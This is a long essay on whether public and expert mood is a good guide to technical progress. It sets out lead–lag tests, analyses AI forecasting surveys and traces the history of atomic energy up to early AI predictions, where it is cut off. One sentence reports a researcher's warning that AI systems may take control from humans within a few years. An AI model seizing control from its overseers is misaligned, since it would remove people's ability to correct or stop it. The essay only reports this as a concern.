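# Public and Expert Mood as a Guide to Technical Progress: Nuclear Energy, Computing, Biotechnology and AI

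## Mood, progress and four ways they could be related

The mood about a technology is the balance of optimism and pessimism about it among experts, the public, the press or investors. People often treat mood as a gauge of progress, concluding that a technology is close when enthusiasm is high and that it has stalled when enthusiasm fades. Nuclear energy, computing and biotechnology have all gone through such swings in mood since the early twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) is going through them now. Judging progress by mood has practical consequences because governments and companies decide how much to spend on safety, and how soon, partly by how near they think a technology is.

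GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 to a poor reception, is a recent example of this habit. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of a newsletter on AI policy, reported that within about a week the general view was that AI was nearing its limits. Much of the disappointment had little to do with the state of the field. The component that sent each question to a suitable model broke, usage limits annoyed customers, and OpenAI had given a modest refinement a name that people associated with big jumps. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks relied on more than mood. In the text reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he cited leading models with similar test scores and companies that kept overtaking one another, and he granted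 that improvement was strong.

Measured progress had not slowed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human, and Transformer noted that GPT-5 was on the existing exponential trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, though it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found rapid improvement. Anyone who took the gloom of August 2025 as a forecast of a slowdown was wrong, but one episode can't settle whether gloom is usually a bad guide.

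### Expectation and evaluation

"Optimist" can mean someone who thinks a technology will work soon or someone who thinks it will do good. An expectation is a belief about whether and when a technology will work, and an evaluation is a belief about whether it will be good or bad for people.

People can be gloomy about a technology and still expect it to progress quickly. In Toronto in November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years, with roughly even odds if development continued as fast as possible. He called the prospect "a terrible situation" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A reader who equates gloom with slow progress would wrongly conclude that Christiano expected AI to advance slowly.

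The two beliefs can still be correlated across groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting world events) and the public. Asked when AI would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, experts gave a median answer of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. When asked about AI's effect on the United States over twenty years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said it would be positive. The groups that expected faster progress were therefore also more likely to expect a good outcome, which may be why people confuse the two beliefs. But a group's evaluation also depends on the subject, and 68.4% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming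 meaningful relationships.

### Four groups and the usual ways to measure them

Expert mood is usually measured by survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a survey that has run since 2016. It asks researchers when AI will reach human-level capabilities and how good or bad the consequences may be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are hopeful about their own field, and that answers depend heavily on wording. Median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about the full automation of labour or about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A change between two rounds therefore means little unless the wording stayed the same.

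Pollsters track the public's mood by repeating the same question over years. The European Union's Eurobarometer polls, for example, are used to calculate an index of optimism, which is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists among people with an opinion. Such polls mostly measure evaluation.

Researchers measure mood in the press by counting articles and coding their tone, which can easily obscure the distinction between the two beliefs. For example, the headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on the same Toronto lectures, describes them as ringing "a three-year alarm bell". A coder who marks only positive or negative tone would record this as pessimism and leave out the expectation of very fast progress.

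Investors show their mood through share prices and the money they commit. Both depend on expected profit, so they also change with interest rates and competition, and a technology can advance quickly while its makers lose money.

### Capability, deployment and benefit

"Progress" can also mean different things. Capability is what a technology can do at its best, in tests or in operation. Deployment is how widely people use it, and benefit is what they gain from using it. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a historic advance in capability, because no cable had carried messages across an ocean before, but its benefit was close to nil. It took a whole day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and it failed for good after three weeks (Korzekwa, 2022, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*).

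The delay between a technical advance and its wider effects can be long. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured changes in the structure of the American labour market back to 1880 and found that steam power and electricity transformed work, but over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too. Someone can hold that view and still accept every measurement of rapid gains in capability.

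The distinction also makes the disappointment of August 2025 seem more reasonable. METR had found that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used without changes, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. A disappointed user could be right about the benefit while misjudging the trend in capability.

A takeoff is a period in which capability or deployment grows much faster than before. (In AI debates the word often has a narrower meaning, which Sacks had in mind, of a single system that improves itself and leaves all others behind.) For example, by Korzekwa's figures, the highest available intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Not every big advance brings a takeoff. Computer hardware improved at a very steady rate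 through several changes of underlying technology.

### The four claims

Mood could stand in any of four relations to progress:

- Mood leads progress. Optimism rises before the technology speeds up and falls before it slows down.
- Mood lags progress. Optimism rises and falls after the technology has already done so.
- Mood runs contrary to progress. High optimism tends to precede slow progress, and deep gloom tends to precede fast progress.
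- Mood has no stable relation to progress. The pattern changes from one technology, period or group to the next.

People who treat enthusiasm as a sign that a breakthrough is near assume that mood leads progress. It could, since insiders see results before anyone else does. It is at least as plausible that mood lags progress, because most people react to products they have already seen. Mood could also move in the opposite direction to progress. This is part of the popular idea of a hype cycle, in which expectations climb to a peak and collapse before they recover.

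The claims mean little unless they specify whose mood and which kind of progress they are about. Four groups, two kinds of belief and two kinds of progress (capability and deployment) make sixteen pairings, and anyone who looks hard enough will find one that fits almost any theory.

### The lead–lag test

We can tell the claims apart by shifting one series in time relative to the other and finding where they match best. As an example, we use an invented technology whose progress in five successive years is 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, and three possible moods.

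| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the year | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mood that lags | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Mood that leads | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrarian mood | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When mood over five years is 1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and progress is 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, the peaks fall in different years. The correlation between mood and the same year's progress is −0.25, on a scale from −1 (perfectly opposed movement) to +1 (perfect agreement). Mood in years 2 to 5 is identical to progress in years 1 to 4 (both are 1, 1, 5, 1), so the correlation between mood and the previous year's progress is +1. The correlation between mood and the following year's progress (1, 1, 1, 5 against 1, 5, 1, 1) is about −0.33. Mood matches the previous year's progress best, so it lags progress by one year.

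If mood is a leading indicator, it best matches later progress. The mood series 1, 5, 1, 1, 1 peaks a year before progress does and perfectly matches the next year's progress. A contrarian indicator also predicts the next year's progress, but with the sign reversed. In the table's last row, each mood of 5 comes before a year of slow progress and the single mood of 1 comes before the jump, so the correlation is −1. If no shift gives a good match, or the best shift varies from case to case, mood and progress have no stable relation.

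In real data, a lagging indicator can be mistaken for a contrarian one. The lagging mood in the example had a mildly negative correlation with the following year's progress because excitement arrived only after the burst of progress was over. Only data covering several rises and falls will separate the two kinds of indicator. The test also has to use progress per year rather than accumulated capability. Accumulated capability in the example is 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, and any mood that happened to rise over the same years would match it fairly well at almost any time shift.

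### What can go wrong

Collections of failed predictions are the most tempting evidence but among the worst, because they leave out the predictions that were right. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. People repeat stories like this because they are funny. Yudkowsky grants that people had also said "decades" when flight really was decades away, and nobody collects those remarks. Suppose an expert announces every January for fifty years that a certain machine will not arrive within ten years, and it arrives at the end of the fiftieth year. Forty of the fifty statements were correct, but a collection of failed predictions would include only one of the ten that were wrong.

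A forecaster can be badly wrong just before an event without having made a mistake in reasoning. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

The remedy is to score everyone's dated forecasts, including the correct ones. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did roughly this for eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His comparison covers a short period and only one technology, but it is better evidence than a list of blunders. Dated records also matter because people commonly revise their memory of what they expected to fit what then happened, as Brown and Michael (2003) describe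 in *A Sociology of Expectations*.

A second difficulty is that there are few independent cases. If the mood in the five-year example had a single peak in a random year, allowing shifts of up to one year would give a perfect match for three of the five possible years, and allowing shifts of up to two years would give one for all five, so a match on one boom proves nothing. Nuclear energy, computing and biotechnology had only a few booms each, and the three fields shared wars, recessions and funding agencies.

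The opinions within a group are also not independent. When experts take cues from one another, their opinions provide much less information than the same number of separate judgements would. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those seated with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky suspects that experts influence one another in a similar way. At one conference, after most of a panel of eminent AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

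The remaining problem is that mood can itself change progress. Brown and Michael argue that promises attract money and coordinate effort, above all where a technology has no product yet. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002 to study such promises, considers expectations decisive for a technology's fortunes. City AM's *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI* makes a similar point about AI, where stories about progress shape how companies allocate capital and whom they plan to hire. If optimism brings money and money brings results, mood will lead progress even though nobody foresaw anything. The lead–lag test can't distinguish this from real foresight. To do that, one has to find out whether money followed the mood and whether the results depended on that money. Gloom can likewise deprive a field of funds, and fear can lead to regulation that holds back deployment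 while capability keeps growing. The effect has limits, since many well-funded promises have failed because the materials did not perform as needed.

### Whether old technologies teach anything about new ones

Some people doubt that the exercise is worthwhile, because anyone who chooses the technology, the years and the measure can draw almost any lesson. They could cite the Wright brothers as evidence that experts are too timid, or the lack of flying cars as evidence that experts are too bold. These doubters would rather study the technology itself. For example, physicists could learn more about the power of a nuclear weapon from the masses of uranium and its fission products than from the history of dynamite.

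Korzekwa cautiously takes the other side. He thinks AI is unlikely to follow the typical path of past inventions, but that this path should still inform a first guess and show where AI departs from it. He concedes that his sample favours dramatic advances with clear measurements, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. One pattern, which bears directly on expert mood, is that specialists tend to disagree about what will work until something does. For example, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in its continuity.

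The sceptics are right that a handful of hand-picked cases cannot yield a reliable rate, such as how often a boom ends in a slump. But a single well-documented case of confident expert doubt shortly before success would be enough to refute the rule that such doubt always means a technology is far off.

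## Atomic energy, 1903 to 1945: expert doubt until shortly before the bomb

The first experts to write about atomic energy were enthusiasts, and confident doubt came later. In 1902 and 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, at McGill University in Montreal, explained radioactivity as the spontaneous change of atoms of one element into atoms of another. They estimated that each gram of radium released at least 15,000 calories a year (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). That is roughly twice what a gram of coal yields when it burns, and radium keeps releasing energy for centuries. Rutherford and Soddy supposed that every atom held a similar store of energy, which they called atomic energy.

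Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives, possibly lacking only a detonator. Newspapers told readers that an ounce of radium would drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected these and dozens of later remarks by scientists and journalists. Their history is a good guide to the mood of a period with hardly any opinion polls.

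The novelist H. G. Wells took up the idea in *The World Set Free* (1914), in which people run industry on atomic energy and then, in a world war set in 1956, destroy the major cities with atomic bombs. Wells and Soddy both expected atomic energy to come and feared what people would do with it. Rutherford, however, told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that every attempt to alter the rate of radioactive decay had failed and that Wells's idea did not look promising at present.

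### The cooler 1920s

In 1919 Rutherford reported that he had changed nitrogen nuclei by firing alpha particles (fast helium nuclei from radioactive substances) at them, and speculation about atomic energy revived. F. W. Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, calculated in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to take the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought that harnessing atomic energy was inevitable but possibly a century away. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it to happen, but only after people had travelled to the Moon.

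Rutherford wrote to a friend in January 1922 that he slept soundly, because if such a release of energy were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. His doubts also reached the public through newspapers. *The Power of the Atom* (1923), a report in New Zealand's *Evening Star* that drew on the *Manchester Guardian*, described an interview with him. According to the report, "the man in the street" had recently hoped that the atom would do all his work. Rutherford thought that uranium and thorium might do this, since they gave out energy anyway, but that the other elements had settled into a final equilibrium. The journalist was rather relieved, believing that a human race with nothing to do would waste away.

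### What Rutherford called moonshine

In 1932 two of Rutherford's colleagues at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, built a machine that fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium and split it into pairs of helium nuclei. One newspaper promised the end of "irksome manual labour". Rutherford rejected such hopes at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the Times report reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he granted that a single collision could release far more energy than the proton supplied. But he said that on average the method was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine".

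Figures that Rutherford gave in a 1936 lecture show the arithmetic behind the remark. Each lithium nucleus that splits releases about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million hits a nucleus. If each proton carries one million electron volts, the experimenter puts in 100 million million electron volts to get 17 million out, or about six million times as much energy as is released. Protons miss because the nucleus is so small, and its positive charge also repels them. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* compares the nucleus to a marble in a football stadium.

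Reports differ on how sweeping Rutherford's remark was. The New York Times limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. In a 1939 biography, he says that commercial use is not likely ever to come. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, calls the remark a "timely word of warning", but a few lines earlier predicts that the neutron will be a powerful research tool. Newspapers in New Zealand dropped the conditions. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) was headed "A theory exploded", and the Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) was headed "Scientists' hopes blasted". Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that quotations from Rutherford change with time and country.

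Other experts were divided. The Associated Press found three American scientists who shared Rutherford's view, including the physicist Isidor Rabi. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying. He was more hopeful than Rutherford, but better aim with protons played no part in the eventual release of atomic energy.

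### Neutrons and the chain reaction

James Chadwick, also at the Cavendish, had identified the neutron in early 1932. It has almost the same mass as a proton but no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it and no energy is needed to drive it in. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome later found that slow neutrons change nuclei more readily than fast ones. The remaining obstacle was producing enough neutrons, because the known sources were weak. A reaction that produced its own neutrons would remove that obstacle.

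Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction after reading about Rutherford's speech. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled stopping at a London traffic light and realising, as he crossed, that a large enough mass of an element could sustain such a reaction if the element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September 1933, the day after the speech, though Szilard was vaguer about the date.

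Some heavy nuclei split when a neutron hits them, a process that physicists later named fission. If each fission causes two more, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8, reaching 1,024 at the tenth doubling and about a million at the twentieth. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so about eighty doublings would split them all. (The physicist Edward Teller put the number at fifty when he told the story on Web of Stories.) The reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one other on average. At an average of 0.9, a thousand fissions would dwindle to about 120 after twenty steps, and the reaction would die out.

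Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. An error in the published mass of helium led him to try beryllium first. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog dates the patent's publication to September 1949. Other physicists showed no enthusiasm, and Szilard told Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. He also asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all ninety-two elements, but Weizmann could not raise the money.

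The gloom that left research short of £2,000 may not have been what delayed atomic energy, because physicists who ran the relevant experiments missed fission. Fermi's group fired neutrons at uranium in the mid-1930s and failed to notice that it was splitting. According to a recollection on the Nuclear Museum's website, a thin sheet that Fermi had put over the sample stopped the fragments. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer saw the fragments from thorium but decided that his counter was faulty. More money would not have helped Scherrer, because he already had the evidence.

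On 21 December 1938 Szilard, the most committed optimist in the field, gave up and wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split in two and that each fission released about 200 million electron volts. When Szilard heard in January of the discovery he had been waiting for, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

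### Did Rutherford mean it?

Rutherford died in 1937, before anyone knew about fission. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that his later negative statements were all part of "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped that nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a serious hint, although Badash and colleagues think it may have been idle chatter.

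But Rutherford's letter about sleeping soundly was private, so it can't have been meant to mislead the public. And in January 1936 he said in a lecture printed in Nature that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce slow ones in quantity with little energy. If he had wanted to hide the route to a weapon, he is unlikely to have published its main requirement. More likely, he thought protons were hopeless, kept an open mind about neutrons and disliked sensational talk. If Jenkin is even partly right, though, public statements, which are most of what survives from this period, are a poor measure of what experts believe.

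### From doubt to a working bomb

The table includes both sceptics and scientists who thought atomic energy was possible, because scoring the sceptics alone would repeat the mistake of collecting only failed predictions. It gives the number of years from each statement to 2 December 1942, when Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor with a self-sustaining chain reaction.

| Date | Scientist | Recorded view | Years to the reactor |
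|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Ernest Rutherford | Power from proton collisions is moonshine | 9 |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Possible, if a reaction started by neutrons releases more neutrons | 8 or 9 |
| December 1934 | Albert Einstein | Efforts to release the energy are fruitless (a newspaper headline's wording) | 8 |
| December 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists will learn to cause explosive nuclear chain reactions | 7 |
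| January 1936 | Niels Bohr | The goal seems remoter as knowledge advances | 7 |
| Early 1939 | Enrico Fermi | A chain reaction is a remote possibility, about 10% | 4 |

The 10% figure comes from Szilard's recollection of the conversation about twenty years later. He had asked Rabi to tell Fermi that work on fission should stay secret, and Fermi had answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he gave his estimate, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Writers on AI risk now retell the exchange, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi's estimate is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Fermi also started measuring at once, and by mid-March 1939 his group and Szilard's had both shown that fission releases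 neutrons.

Doubt about a bomb lasted longer. Bohr argued in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was nearly right about the scale, since the American project cost two billion dollars. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that most physicists then imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. The expert view changed in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. The Trinity test of a plutonium bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, came less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

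### How secrecy hid the evidence

For the first year after the discovery of fission, the public learned about it almost as fast as the experts did. The physicist Luis Alvarez read the news in the San Francisco Chronicle at the barber's and rushed out to tell his student. In May 1939 the New York Times reporter William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide, far larger than anything physicists were estimating.

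Szilard wanted to keep information from reaching Germany. He had proposed an agreement among physicists as early as 1935, and in February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris suggesting that they might hold back results on neutrons. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to delay his own paper when Szilard and Teller outvoted him. The Paris group published anyway, and the Columbia physicists followed in mid-April. A week later the Paris group published an estimate of more than three neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

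The campaign succeeded a year later. In June 1940, as the German army was defeating France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. By Weart's account, the censorship was total within a few weeks. Physicists withheld the finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made a reactor practical, and the prediction that reactors could produce a new bomb material, later named plutonium. German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and gave up on using carbon in a reactor.

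These were some of the best reasons anyone had for optimism, and the public could not see them. From mid-1940, an outsider who followed the journals saw fewer papers on a subject that had been exciting. Anyone who took this as a sign of failure would have been wrong, because progress was speeding up.

### The four claims, for experts and for the public

Expert optimism was a poor leading indicator for most of the period. The enthusiasm of 1903 came almost forty years before the first working reactor, and doubt was common in the five years before fission was discovered. Expert mood did lead capability after January 1939, when many physicists came to expect a chain reaction well before one existed, but they were relying on a specific discovery and changed their minds only after they heard of it. That early change also counts against the claim that mood lags capability. The contrarian claim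 fits the gloom of the mid-1930s, but it doesn't fit Rutherford's doubts in 1914 and the early 1920s, which preceded many more years without usable energy. Over the whole period, the claim that fits experts best is that mood had no stable relation to progress.

The public's mood is harder to judge, because nearly all the evidence comes from the press. Press excitement followed scientific news within days, rising after laboratory announcements in 1903, 1932 and 1939 and sinking when Rutherford spoke in 1933. It did not track capability as regularly. The excitement of 1932 came ten years before the reactor and concerned a machine that worked on a different principle. The excitement of 1939 also came before the reactor, but secrecy then removed the evidence readers needed to update their expectations. Only one case, the "blasted" hopes of 1933, supports the contrarian claim, which is too little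 to establish it.

The doubters were right about the methods they knew. Firing protons at lithium did not become a source of power, and a bomb of natural uranium would have failed. Badash and colleagues point out that most optimists hoped to make known processes more efficient, and that no one predicted that a heavy nucleus would break in two.

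## Atomic power and thinking machines, 1945 to 1973: equal optimism, unequal results

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, nobody could dismiss atomic energy as fantasy, and journalists and scientists turned to its peacetime uses. Newsweek's examples included atomic cars, power plants for single homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to warm the wearer in winter and cool them in summer. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) notes that even the keenest enthusiasts expected civilian uses to take many years. Over the next three decades, experts had similarly high hopes for electronic computers and artificial intelligence. The three technologies are useful to compare because they were developed in the United States over the same period, and the US government paid for much of the early work on each. If optimism predicts progress, all three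 should have advanced about equally.

### What the public thought of the atom

In surveys from the summer of 1946, half of Americans said that the atomic bomb did not worry them at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried (Eberhart, 1947). Most of the unworried accepted that the bomb was dangerous but left the problem to the government or the scientists. Well over a third expected the United States to find a defence against the bomb before any other country could build one, reasoning that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence. Experts were much more pessimistic about a defence, and they were right. There was still none when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

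Those answers concern a weapon, as do the best-known early Gallup polls. Time reported that the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% in September 1945 to 55% in a later poll. Walker and Wellock describe the few early polls on atomic power itself as highly favourable and the press coverage as overwhelmingly positive. But *The two faces of nuclear energy*, an industry group's review of five decades of polling, finds images of both promise and peril from the start.

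### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency to use for electricity, medicine and farming. Much of the speech, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), was about the danger of atomic war, but Eisenhower also said that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" because the capability already existed.

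He was right about capability in a narrow sense, since an experimental reactor in Idaho had produced a little electricity in December 1951. But Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, list the government's reactor projects at the time of the speech and conclude that none promised significant civilian power within the decade. The country did not need atomic power soon, either. According to Walker and Wellock, officials were in a hurry mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race" and the prestige that came with it. Their optimism was therefore partly diplomacy, and listeners could not have judged from it how near cheap atomic electricity was.

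Governments also worked to create enthusiasm. *Engaging the Atom* (Kaijser, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2021) describes an exhibition at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in summer 1957, where most of the 750,000 visitors seemed fascinated by the blue glimmer of a small working reactor. The organisers, who included ministries and industrial companies, wanted to make the Dutch "atomic minded". A week after the opening, the government sent parliament a plan for a swift transition to nuclear energy. The Netherlands later built two power reactors.

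### Too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted in a speech to science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The AEC made American nuclear weapons and also promoted civilian reactors. Critics of nuclear power have quoted "too cheap to meter" ever since as an example of the industry's false promises.

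Defenders of the industry reply that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but the evidence clearly favours fission, the splitting of uranium. A trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, made the case for fusion in 1980. Strauss championed a fusion programme that was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it in public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, finds no support for the fusion reading in Strauss's papers. The rest of the speech was about fission. A few days later, when radio interviewers asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles" (an early name for reactors), he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

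Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself, which matters more for judging expert mood. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the phrase "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and even with free fuel customers would have to pay for the plant and the wires. The magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion". A 1957 symposium of the American Management Association concluded that the atomic industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. That was a good forecast, since the boom in orders came in 1966. Strauss's phrase therefore greatly overstates the optimism of the industry, where people were rather cautious.

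### Reactor orders before reactor results

The caution gave way after December 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt (MW) nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. That was about $128 per kilowatt, low enough to undercut the makers of coal-fired plants. People called such contracts "turnkey" because the buyer had only to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped it would open up the market. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* calls such offers loss leaders. The chairman of the AEC, however, told President Lyndon Johnson that the contract was an "economic breakthrough".

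Westinghouse responded with turnkey offers of its own. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped, but utilities had begun to order reactors at ordinary prices. Walker and Wellock give these figures:

| Year | Reactors ordered in the US | Nuclear share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

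Counts of reactor orders differ slightly. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 1* lists seven in 1965. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* puts the nuclear share at under 40% in 1968 and about 15% in the first nine months of 1969, as delays and rising costs deterred buyers. Orders then recovered and peaked at about forty reactors in 1973, just before a long collapse.

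The buyers had very little evidence to go on. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues calculate in *Innovation Pathway Study* (2016) that utilities had ordered 70,000 MW of reactors before the first full-scale commercial plants began operating in 1968 and 1969. That is nearly a third of the 222,000 MW they ordered in the twelve years after the first private order. Manufacturers were also selling reactors of 800 to 1,000 MW when they had operating experience only with units of 200 MW or less, a practice known as design by extrapolation.

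In most industries, costs fall as builders gain experience. Gillespie and colleagues found a "reverse learning curve" in American nuclear power, with construction costs (after inflation) and building times rising throughout the period. One reason was that utilities built larger reactors. These would have been cheaper per kilowatt than small ones if both had taken equally long to build, but they were more complex and took so much longer that they cost more. About half of the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply lessons from a first project to a second. Safety regulators also required changes. In its review of 1973, the AEC blamed licensing delays, late equipment, inflation and a shortage of skilled workers, among other things, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. Gillespie and colleagues could not work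 out how much each cause contributed.

Holl and colleagues list three commercial plants in 1960, with a combined capacity of 345 MW, and nineteen in 1970, with about 7,600 MW. Capacity therefore grew 22-fold in ten years, but from a tiny base. Eight of the largest reactors on order in 1970 would supply at least as much as all nineteen plants. Oyster Creek opened sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech.

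The public grew more worried during the same years. A dispute over fallout from weapons tests in the late 1950s made people anxious about radiation from any source, and protests helped to stop proposed plants in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a burst cooling pipe on a small model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. The AEC nevertheless tried to hide it from the public and even from Congress, much as wartime secrecy had hidden reasons for optimism about atomic energy.

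### What the founders of AI predicted

Artificial intelligence began as a field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. People now often cite its founders' forecasts as proof that AI experts always promise too much. Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, traced many of these forecasts to their original sources so that he could read them in context. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The clearest forecasts from the period came from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky:

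| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain in about 20 years |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Machines able to take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far cleverer than any human, more probably than not before 2000 |
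| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | The same far cleverer machine in about 1994, give or take ten years |

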